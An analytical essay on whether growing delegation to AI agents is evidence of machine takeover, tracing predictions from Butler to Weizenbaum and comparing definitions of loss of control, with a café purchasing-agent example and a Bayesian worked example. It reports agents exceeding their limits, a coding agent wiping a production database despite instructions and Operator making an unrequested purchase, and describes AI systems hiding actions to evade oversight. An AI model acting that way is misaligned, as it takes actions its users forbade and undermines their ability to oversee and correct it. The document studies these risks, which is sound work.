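# Whether growing delegation to AI agents is partial evidence of machine takeover

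## What did Turing, Wiener and others predict about machines taking control?

The idea that machines might come to control human affairs appeared in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and several of the people who worked on the first electronic computers took it up again in the 1950s and 1960s. Today people and institutions leave many decisions to software, such as which shares to buy, how to move goods through a warehouse, which posts to show first and how to write a program. Some observers see this as the first stage of what the early writers predicted, while others see it as ordinary automation that a firm or a government can end when it likes. The dispute depends partly on what the early writers predicted, and their predictions differed.

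In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory makes bottles faster than anyone buys them, and the unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He chose the goal himself, no machine resisted him, and nothing in the story prevents him from switching the factory off. Yet for those six months he lacked the kind of control that would have saved him. This could be described as a machine taking control of a business or as a man running a business badly. This report is about the choice between those descriptions on a much larger scale.

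Delegation means letting a machine make or carry out a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make and is still entitled to make. A factory owner, for example, might delegate the decision of how many bottles to produce. Much of the delegation now under discussion is to AI agents, which are software systems that use an AI model and tools to pursue a task over several steps with limited human direction. The model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce text or code. The tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a computer's command line, let the system act on that output. A traveller who tells an agent to find and book a flight delegates both the choice and the purchase.

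Machine takeover means a lasting state in which machines, not people, determine the outcomes that matter most to a society. Wiener's factory falls far short of that because it is one business and bankruptcy ends the episode. Takeover is also more than loss of control, which means that people can no longer prevent, limit or undo what machines do. Under some definitions, loss of control can be brief.

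### Butler and dependence on machines

Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press* of Christchurch in June 1863, under the name Cellarius. The letter applied Charles Darwin's theory, published less than four years earlier in *On the Origin of Species*, to machines. Butler argued that machines descend from earlier machines, as the watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that people select among them by keeping and improving the most useful ones, much as natural selection acts on plants and animals. In doing so, he wrote, people give machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which will one day be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people.

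Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones. He thought humanity would probably be better off as a domestic animal than in its present wild state, and he called the interests of the two races "inseparable". People often forget that the machines in this first takeover prediction never attack anyone. They gain their position because each improvement suits the person who makes it.

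Butler also thought one sign of the process was already visible, in that more men every day were spending their working lives tending machines. The letter ends with a mock call to arms, urging readers to destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, Butler writes, the objection "proves that the mischief is already done", because people have created something they can no longer destroy and have even come to accept their bondage.

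This argument is too broad. Butler counted the lever, the wedge and the screw as early forms of mechanical life, and for a very long time no human society could have given those up without starving. His test therefore cannot distinguish a society ruled by machines from one that merely uses tools. It also leaves out machines' dependence on people, although Butler had said a few paragraphs earlier that machines depend on people for the continuance of their kind. A narrower form of the test avoids these objections. One can ask whether the people who rely on a particular machine could stop using it, and what they would lose if they did. The answer will differ from machine to machine.

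It is uncertain how seriously Butler meant any of it. The letter is at least half a joke, and he soon wrote a second article for the same newspaper from a different point of view. He rewrote and enlarged the letter in 1865, and drew on both pieces for his novel *Erewhon* (1872). In the preface to a later edition of the novel, he traced the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), which he thought quite sound, to the second article and not to the warning about machines.

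Erewhon is a remote country whose people have abolished nearly all machinery. The narrator learns why from "The Book of the Machines", a treatise that a local professor wrote centuries before. The professor concedes that existing machines are harmless, but he fears how fast they have developed compared with animals and plants, and how the servant turns into the master by steps too small to notice. He argues that people already depend on machines to live and multiply and would suffer terribly without them, so each year of delay makes the remedy more painful. He convinces his countrymen, who destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reach by haggling. Their civil war over the question reportedly kills half the population. A rival author in the novel argues unsuccessfully that machines are only extra limbs that people carry outside the body to extend their powers.

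The novel therefore differs from the letter on whether people can give up their machines, the point that matters most here. In the letter they cannot, which shows that they are slaves, but in the novel they do, with catastrophic results. Dependence in *Erewhon* increases by degrees over time, and until the end people can still escape it.

### Turing and Good on superior intelligence

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, cited the novel. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Turing (1951) asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible, and to consider what would follow if people built them.

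Turing expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but he thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines meant. He predicted that the machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that people should therefore expect the machines "to take control" sooner or later, an outcome for which he cited Butler's *Erewhon*.

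Turing gave reasons why machines might come to think better than people, but none why better thinking should bring power, so his "therefore" rests on an unstated assumption. Even a brilliant adviser governs only if people act on the advice or lose the ability to refuse it. The reference to *Erewhon* does not supply the missing reason. Butler's professor expected machines to rule because people could not live without them, and he worried about them well before they could think at all. Turing kept the ending of Butler's story but attributed it to the machines' superior thinking instead of human dependence.

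In another warning of the same year, Turing again described machines more intelligent than people but did not predict that they would take control. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes him as saying that people might keep such machines in a subservient position, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that the species would still "feel greatly humbled". Turing evidently thought machines could surpass people in intelligence without taking control, though he left open what would determine whether one led to the other.

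I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, supplied a mechanism for the part of the prediction about intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

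In setting that condition, Good assumed that people would have to ask the machine how to control it, so their control would depend from the start on its willingness to help. An ultraintelligent machine, as he defined it, need not be willing. Unlike most others who made such predictions, Good also gave a date. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but not against his reasoning about machine design.

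Delegation comes late in Good's account. In an IBM lecture seven years earlier, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had said that once the explosion occurs "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines" and people will no longer need to work. The result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In this sequence, people hand over decisions because machines have already become better at all of them. Good had no reason to see a firm letting a mediocre program reorder its stock as the start of that process. Only delegating the design of better machines would bear on his forecast, and even then the machine would have to do the work better than its designers.

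### Wiener on speed, and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave the lecture that includes the bottle factory example in Chicago in December 1959. In it, he argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore intervene in its operation at any time. He complained that people had used this belief to dismiss Butler.

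Wiener granted that in principle people can sooner or later understand any machine they make. But within a limited range machines act much faster than people do, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished its task. They can still criticise what it did, but too late to matter. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees. The argument does not depend on machines being more intelligent than people. Wiener explicitly said that machines can outdo people in performing a task without surpassing them in intellect, and he believed that for a long time to come there would always be some level at which the brain was better.

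Wiener's evidence came from IBM's checkers (draughts) program. The simplest game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, and picks the move with the highest total. The IBM program instead adjusted its weights by looking back over the record of past games, working out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and using those from then on. After 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the man who had programmed it, although it remained clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

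Wiener was using the word "control" loosely. The programmer could no longer foresee the moves or win the game, but he could stop it whenever he liked, and losing at checkers did him no harm. Wiener needed a case in which someone who cannot foresee what a machine will do also cannot stop it in time, and a medical comparison brought him closer to one. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles and the nerves to move them, but he falls because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, an operator can have a working switch and not know when to use it until it is too late. The sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it, would have drowned before he found the right spell in his master's library.

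Wiener also warned about machines' goals, since speed alone does no harm if a machine is doing what people want. He expected that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to fire missiles, and that they would have to train them on war games because nobody can gather enough experience of real nuclear war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. In a passage that researchers still quote, he combined his concerns about speed and goals, writing that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot interrupt, because the action is "so fast and irrevocable", then we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really desire. The disaster happens only if the machine outruns its operators, nobody can undo what it does, and its goal is wrong. The bottle factory owner's ruin depended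 on all three conditions, so a daily stock report or a buyer for the bottles would have prevented it.

Elsewhere in the same essay, Wiener came closer to Turing's view. He argued that a slaveholder wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He imagined a clever Greek slave who must often have directed the actions of his duller Roman master when he was supposed to obey. The Roman still holds his title and gives orders, but the slave decides what happens. Wiener wrote that as machines become more efficient and work at a "higher psychological level", the dominance Butler foresaw comes nearer. Unlike the argument from speed, this one depends on intelligence, though the slave gains control only because the master has left the thinking to him.

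Newspapers treated Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, and IBM had a stake in whether he was right. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* the same year. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the refutation's central passage, in which Samuel objected that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and "does not possess a will". Samuel held that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

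This reply answers some of the predictions well. It counts against Butler's picture of machines as a rival race, and against Turing's prediction if "taking control" requires machines that want it. It also removes some of the mystery from the checkers program, which found its unforeseen strategies by a procedure that Samuel had written line by line. But it does not answer the bottle factory example, in which the owner asked for "maximum productivity" and got it. Wiener chose genies and talismans because they do exactly what people ask of them, and a machine without a will can still carry out a badly chosen instruction faster than anyone can withdraw it. The reply also does not address the common case in which one person writes the program and another relies on it, where the program may do what the programmer intended without the user knowing what that was.

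Samuel himself later supplied evidence that the point about will did not apply to Wiener. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a comment on a paper Wiener wrote in 1952, quotes Wiener as saying that the dangers of the machine are not those of an independent will and come merely from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". The two men agreed on that, but differed over how much damage human stupidity could do through a fast machine. Samuel thought history had settled the matter. In his view, Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, his fears had proved largely unjustified, and the computer had done a great deal of good. That verdict is fair for the period it covers, but it is weaker evidence against Wiener's argument, which concerned learning machines, because these still had few practical uses in 1981. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had underestimated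 computers in 1952, when he thought they would be unable to store and process information, which became their main use.

Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and described its aim as finding methods for problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". He thought people had nothing to fear from this delegation as long as machines carry out human intentions.

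### Weizenbaum on computers that nobody can remove

Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught computer science at MIT, gave the last of the classic warnings in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions, and it disturbed him how readily people confided in it. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, took the book's subject to be the immorality of applying computers "to tasks that ought to be done only by humans". Much of Weizenbaum's argument is moral. In his view, for example, a judge should not hand sentencing to a program, even if the program would give the same sentences as a judge. This argument is about what people should delegate, and it doesn't depend on machines ever taking control.

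In the book, Weizenbaum also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on machines being clever. A computer becomes indispensable to a structure once it is "so enmeshed in various vital substructures" that it can't be removed "without fatally impairing the whole structure" (quoted in Carr, 2008). Weizenbaum admitted that this is nearly a tautology, but he thought it worth stating as a reminder that bringing a computer into a complex activity may be an irreversible commitment, even though nobody intends it as one. An organisation that could manage without a computer chooses to install one. It then rearranges its staff, records and procedures around the machine, and after some years the old way of working no longer exists. Weizenbaum argued that American society after the war did not need computers to survive, but came to need them because government and business had adopted them with so little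 hesitation.

Weizenbaum's case also depends on people no longer understanding the systems they cannot remove. Being unable to remove something does not by itself hand over control. Modern cities cannot do without electricity, for example, but nobody concludes that electricity governs them. Many programmers add to a large program over many years, until the original programmers have left and no one knows the whole of it. People then hesitate to change it, because any serious change might make it fail. The institution goes on deciding cases by rules it can neither explain nor safely alter. Weizenbaum thought people might never come to understand such systems, whereas Wiener had worried that understanding would come too late.

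Whether this would amount to machine takeover is debatable. One could say that the machine determines the outcomes, since no living person does, or equally, with Samuel, that the outcomes still express the old intentions of people who are now gone. Either way, a series of reasonable purchases has left the society unable to change its mind. Weizenbaum's version also improves on Butler's because it can be tested. An institution can find out whether it could remove a given computer, whereas nobody will ever try to destroy all of humanity's machines, which is what Butler asked about.

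### Where delegation stands in each prediction

The five writers differ on whether machines would gain control through human dependence or superior intelligence. Butler and Weizenbaum emphasized dependence and treated the machine's quality as secondary. On their view, delegation is the early stage of takeover, because people hand over tasks they could still perform and gradually find it harder to stop. Turing and Good thought superior intelligence had to come first, so delegating everyday decisions to machines less capable than people plays no part in their arguments. Wiener's position was in between. He thought the danger came from delegation combined with speed and irrevocable action, and that growing intelligence would make it worse.

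It is therefore a mistake to cite automated trading or software agents as something Turing predicted. They fit Butler's prediction better, but his is also easier to satisfy, since nearly any useful machine will produce some dependence. None of the five said how much delegation would be too much.

| Author | Route to machine control | Early sign | Is delegation itself an early stage? | Must superior intelligence come first? |
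|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | People come to depend on machines and cannot give them up | More and more people spend their lives tending machines | Yes | No |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines outstrip human thought and then take control | People struggle to follow what the machines mean | No | Yes |
| Wiener, 1960 | Machines act too fast for people to understand and stop them | Understanding arrives after the action is over | Yes, where the action is fast and irrevocable | No, though it adds to the danger |
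| Good, 1966 | Machines design better machines, in an intelligence explosion | A machine outdoes people at designing machines | No, the handover follows the explosion | Yes |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Institutions rebuild themselves around programs that nobody understands | Removing the computer would wreck the institution | Yes | No |

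## How does delegating a decision differ from losing control of it?

There may be no fixed amount of delegation that is too much. A company can let software place all its orders and still control its purchasing if it can see what the software buys and could go back to human buyers next week. Another company may delegate far fewer orders and be unable to take them back. Explaining the difference requires an account of control.

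### What being in control requires

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that long discussions of loss of control rarely establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner doesn't control the draw, since she could not win it reliably. A farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook. The definition concerns whether people get what they want, and making other things obey is only one way of doing that.

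On this account, a person or organisation needs four things to be in control, including the ability to set goals and to replace them when they fail or stop being useful. It also needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the result to begin again. A thermostat does this with the temperature of a room, and a company does it with sales figures, meetings and instructions.

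To have control, a system also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, after the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's 1956 law. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Capacity counts only if the system will use it, so a strong heater may also fail in a blizzard if its owner has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, an emergency stop that the staff would never dare to press adds nothing to a company's control.

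Finally, the parts of an organisation must pursue goals that serve its overall goals, at least where their work overlaps. A delivery company needs its drivers to aim to reach their stops on time, but it doesn't matter whether they also want to learn the guitar.

Control in this sense always belongs to someone and applies at some level. The delivery company does not control how a driver takes a bend, but it can control whether parcels arrive on the right day. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that gaining control in one area tends to mean giving it up in another. A firm that dictates every step to its researchers, for instance, may prevent them from solving the problem it hired them to solve.

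Delegating a decision is not by itself a loss of control. A manager who stops choosing the office's printer paper gives up control of that choice, but may gain time to control the budget. She loses control of the budget only if the delegated purchases start to undermine it and she can't correct them.

Chin and colleagues also conclude that people can lose control through AI far less capable than superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. People can lose control without a machine gaining it. For example, large amounts of fabricated evidence make a court less able to reach sound verdicts, even though no machine is judging cases.

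The conclusion follows from their definition, but the definition is easy to satisfy. They regard some control as lost whenever one of the four requirements fails, and they accept that nobody meets all four perfectly. A truck driver who has a severe heart attack loses control in their sense, and a company could lose it because of a flood or a bad accountant. Finding that people have lost some control in a field that uses AI is therefore very weak evidence that machines are taking over. How strong the evidence is depends largely on which goal people can no longer reach and whether they can recover.

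### The right to decide and actual influence

Delegation leaves a person or institution with the right to make the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, showed that this right can bring little effective control over the decision. The paper calls the right formal authority and the control real authority. Wiener's Roman master had formal authority, while his clever slave had real authority.

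In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous. Both can study the projects. The boss learns enough to choose well with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore makes the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, although the boss always has the right to overrule him. Suppose *e* is 0.9. If the boss studies the projects carefully and *E* is 0.8, the subordinate decides 18 per cent of the time. If she is busy and *E* falls to 0.1, he decides 81 per cent of the time under the same rules and contract.

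This need not be bad for the boss. If she usually likes the project the subordinate prefers, she gets most of what she wants with little work. If she doesn't, she can study the next set of projects more closely. As long as she can do that with reasonable effort, the subordinate has real authority only because she lets him have it. If she could no longer understand the projects however hard she studied them, she would keep the same formal rights but have no way to use them.

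Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, and part of their argument applies less well to software. They held that one reason to give subordinates formal authority is that having more say encourages initiative, but a program does not need that encouragement. Their point about overload also applies to software. A person who must approve more proposals than she can read has handed over real authority, even if she still has formal authority.

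### Must control be hard to regain?

Definitions of loss of control mostly agree on what people lose, but differ on whether people must also be unable to get it back. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared two definitions that came out of wide consultation. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides developers in complying with the EU's AI Act, describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and this includes temporary loss. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by a large international group of experts, covers only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

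Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. The Code, read literally, covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but the Report's definition does not, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant impact on the EU market.

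Newer definitions still differ on the condition about regaining control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed this condition, so that regaining control must now be "either extremely costly or impossible", although its executive summary keeps the old wording. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between extremely costly and impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), instead depends on whether the operator can still prevent or constrain unintended outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. In September 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a definition under which people have lost control once they can't reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously, with no condition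 about regaining control (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

The change from "no clear path" to "extremely costly" matters for delegation. Weizenbaum described computers that an institution could not remove without wrecking itself. There is a clear path to removing one, since somebody can switch it off and rebuild the institution around people, but taking that path would be ruinous. The 2026 wording therefore fits this case better than the older wording did.

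Stix and colleagues suggest grading events by their severity and persistence instead of drawing one line. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again. The grading has three categories:

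- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The wiped database is a deviation, and so is the case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had told it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, adapting a threshold the US government used in 2011 to identify events of national importance.

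To see how other writers used the term, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. All four strict scenarios involved human extinction. From this they infer that "loss of control" does not cover events below the threshold, and so did not cover anything AI had yet done. That is a reasonable account of how people use the term, but people who write scenarios to warn of catastrophe naturally choose large ones, so the review tells us little about whether smaller losses of control occur.

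The method has another weakness, which matters more for delegation. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, while acknowledging that the two need not be equivalent. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both scales, and the graph cannot show a loss that is permanent but small. A gradual takeover could consist of many such losses, each too small to alarm anyone. The study left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, but it does warn that people can lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened.

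### Passive and active loss of control

People can gradually lose control of AI systems without the systems resisting. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 distinguished passive from active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, but the decisions are "too opaque, complex, or fast to allow for or incentivise meaningful oversight". In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing. Among its reasons for concern about passive loss, the report cited automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on automated recommendations, and competition, which can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose.

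The phrase "allow for or incentivise" covers both people who cannot oversee a system because it is too fast or too complicated for them and people who could oversee it but have no reason to. The second group resembles the busy boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, and they could resume oversight whenever they had a reason. They have lost control only if they would no longer understand what they saw when they checked.

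The 2026 edition still distinguishes passive from active loss of control, but only in a footnote. The footnote defines passive loss of control as broad adoption of AI undermining human control through over-reliance, and limits the section on loss of control to the active kind. A separate section on human autonomy includes some discussion of similar scenarios.

This affects how to read the edition's conclusion that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks. Those capabilities include evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and preventing people from taking countermeasures. A machine would need them to escape from people trying to control it, but not to become irreplaceable in an office whose staff had forgotten how to work without it, so the conclusion gives no reassurance about passive loss of control. Even for active loss of control, it rests on evidence from before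 December 2025. The UN panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who also led the Report, said in September 2026 that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it had come together that summer in a real system.

The same caution applies to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues. They examined 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. They excluded passive loss of control and loss of control through delegation.

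Uuk and colleagues take their account of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who comes close to treating full delegation as loss of control by definition. Under what he calls delegated control, a system acts on its estimate of what people would approve of, without waiting for a command. He argues that people who delegated all decisions this way would lose control, because the system would no longer follow their commands or intentions. On this view, people cannot reliably control a system whose actions they cannot predict.

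Chin and colleagues' shepherd is a counterexample, since he controls his flock without being able to predict where each sheep will step. Similarly, a manager may not know which supplier her buyer will choose, but she can read the invoice, cancel the order and hire another buyer. Unpredictability is dangerous when people cannot correct the result, either because the action is over too quickly, as Wiener feared, or because they no longer have the means. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest in the case where people delegate everything at once, because nobody would then be able to correct the results.

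### Undoing an action and taking back a decision

Whether people can correct a delegated decision depends partly on what the machine has done. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up work. They list reversibility, or how far people can undo a task's effects, among the features that bear on how to delegate it. People can discard a draft email or remove a flag from a database entry, but they can't take back an email sent outside the company, and deleting the database can do lasting damage. The authors recommend stricter arrangements for authority and liability where the effects are irreversible.

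A task is reversible if its results can be undone. A delegation is reversible if the people who handed over the decision can take it back in practice without unacceptable losses, and the two often differ. A trading firm may let a program make trades that nobody can undo, yet still be able to stop using the program this evening. An office may use an agent only to draft stock lists, which a clerk could delete, but have no clerks left who know how to draft one. Anyone who considered only whether the task is reversible would worry about the trading firm and not about the office.

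Irreversibility still matters for control, because stopping an agent cannot undo harm it has already done. An organisation that delegates irreversible actions has to notice errors sooner.

### A purchasing agent at four stages

These ideas combine into four questions about any delegation: whether people can notice an error, stop it in time, change the goal, and do without the agent.

No single source contains all four questions. The questions about noticing, stopping and changing the goal correspond to the control loop and the setting of goals in Chin and colleagues' account, and "in time" reflects Wiener's concern about speed. The question about doing without the agent comes from the definitions that depend on the cost of regaining control, and from Weizenbaum's example of a computer that nobody can remove. There is no separate question about whether the agent's goals match its users' goals.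 A mismatch makes errors more likely, but the four questions are about what people can do once an error occurs, whatever caused it.

The head office of an imaginary chain of forty cafés employs three buyers to order coffee, milk and paper cups, and brings in an AI agent to help them. A supplier then starts packing its cups in cases of 1,000 instead of 100 and raises the price per case accordingly. The agent misses the change and keeps asking for forty cases, which is now ten times as many cups as the cafés need.

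At the first stage the agent only suggests orders, and the buyers place them. When a buyer enters the order on the supplier's website, she sees a bill ten times as large as usual, looks into it, and corrects the number of cases. The mistake takes her a few minutes to fix.

At the next stage the agent prepares each order and sends it once a buyer clicks to approve it. Each buyer now approves 200 orders a day, and an order for forty cases of cups looks exactly like last month's. The buyer can refuse any order, so she keeps formal authority over every purchase. But if she clicks without checking the price, the agent has made the decision, and the chain won't discover any mistake until the delivery arrives.

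At the third stage the agent places orders without the buyers' approval. The buyers get an alert whenever an order costs more than twice the usual amount, and the suppliers accept cancellations until the evening. When the alert goes off in the afternoon, a buyer suspends the agent, cancels the cups and places the next morning's orders by hand. The chain has delegated every order, yet it may have better control of its purchasing than when tired buyers were clicking to approve everything.

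Two years later the agent still places every order under the same rules, but the three buyers have left and nobody has replaced them. The contract prices, delivery days and suppliers' contacts exist only in the agent's records, in a form the staff can't use. When the alert about the cups goes off, a manager can't tell whether it indicates a mistake or a bulk discount, because nobody remembers how many cups a case used to hold. She presses the stop button, which still works. By the third day the cafés have run out of milk, so she turns the agent back on and pays for the cups.

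| Stage | Can people notice an error? | Can they stop it in time? | Can they change the goal? | Can they do without the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent suggests | Yes, when placing the order | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Agent acts after approval | Only if the buyer checks | Yes, if she notices | Yes | Yes, at once |
| Agent acts alone, with a usable stop | Yes, through the alert | Yes, until the evening | Yes | Yes, with some extra work |
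| Agent acts alone, after staff and records have gone | They see the alert but cannot interpret it | They can press stop but cannot leave the agent off | They can enter a new goal but cannot check the result | Not for months |

The amount delegated is the same in the last two stages, since the agent places 100 per cent of orders without approval in both. The difference is in recoverability, which means how quickly, how fully and at what cost people can take the decision back. The agent has not changed. It is no more intelligent than before and does not resist being switched off, so testing the agent alone would not detect the change in recoverability.

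Whether the final stage counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The EU Code, read narrowly, would not cover it, because the manager can still shut the agent down. Stix and colleagues would at most call it a deviation, since the damage is far below $1.4 billion, although it is harder to contain than a deviation is supposed to be. The final stage fits the description of passive loss of control, except that buying paper cups is not a very important decision. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the chain has lost control of its purchasing but may still control its larger goal of selling coffee at a profit.

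The stages are less clear-cut in practice. Operator's user asked only for advice, as at the first stage, but the agent acted on its own. An organisation can therefore be mistaken about which stage it has reached, and what its agent is technically able to do is a better guide than the instructions it has given the agent.

For a single company, the final stage could reasonably be called ordinary dependence. The chain would be in similar trouble if it had handed its purchasing to a human contractor, and nobody would call that a takeover by contractors. If a rival agent could learn the job within a week, the chain could even replace its current agent, but it could not do without agents altogether, because nobody on its staff could do the work. If every company were in the same position, nobody could go back to human buyers, however many agents competed for the business. Machine takeover would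 have to be a loss of this wider kind, and evidence about one company's purchasing can't establish it.

Even then, it would matter who had gained the control the cafés had lost. Suppose the company that sells the agent can change the agent's goal remotely, and does so to favour suppliers who pay it. The chain would no longer control its purchasing, but people would still be deciding which cups it bought.

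## When would growing delegation count as evidence of a takeover?

Outsiders rarely know as much about a company as the café example gives us. They usually learn only that some firm, industry or government delegates more to AI agents than it did a year ago. This is evidence of a takeover only to the extent that we should expect it more if a takeover is under way than if one isn't. People delegate more whenever a tool gets cheaper or better, and they would do so even if machines were never going to take control. Someone who fears a takeover may still see growing delegation as a sign of one, much as Butler did when he noticed how many men spent their working lives tending machines.

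### Comparing two hypotheses

Suppose there are two possibilities. On the takeover path, present trends will lead to machine takeover unless people change course. Under ordinary automation, people keep handing tasks to machines but can still take them back. The two may look the same for years, because a firm could buy the same software for the same reasons in either case.

An observation supports the takeover path only if it is more probable on that path than under ordinary automation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls this the weak likelihood principle. It follows from a theorem of the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, which is easiest to apply using odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then says:

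odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the hypothesis against its rival, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however dramatic the observation is.

It is therefore not enough for an observation to fit the takeover path. The political scientist Andrew Bennett explains in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* that evidence can fit a theory and still lower its probability if the evidence fits a rival theory even better.

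Doctors can often use records to calculate a test's likelihood ratio, dividing the rate of positive results in patients who have a disease by the rate in patients who don't. No such records exist for machine takeovers, so the numbers below are illustrative.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader puts the probability that the world is on the takeover path at 10%, then learns that delegation to AI agents has risen for several years. She would have expected this with probability 0.95 on the takeover path, because a takeover could also happen without it, for example if an AI system seized control of things nobody had delegated to it. Under ordinary automation she would have expected it with probability 0.85, since firms tend to delegate whatever saves them money. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, so her odds go from 1 to 9 to about 1.12 to 9, and the probability rises to only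 about 11%.

If delegation had not risen, the corresponding probabilities would have been 0.05 and 0.15, a ratio of one third, and her 10% would have fallen to about 3.6%.

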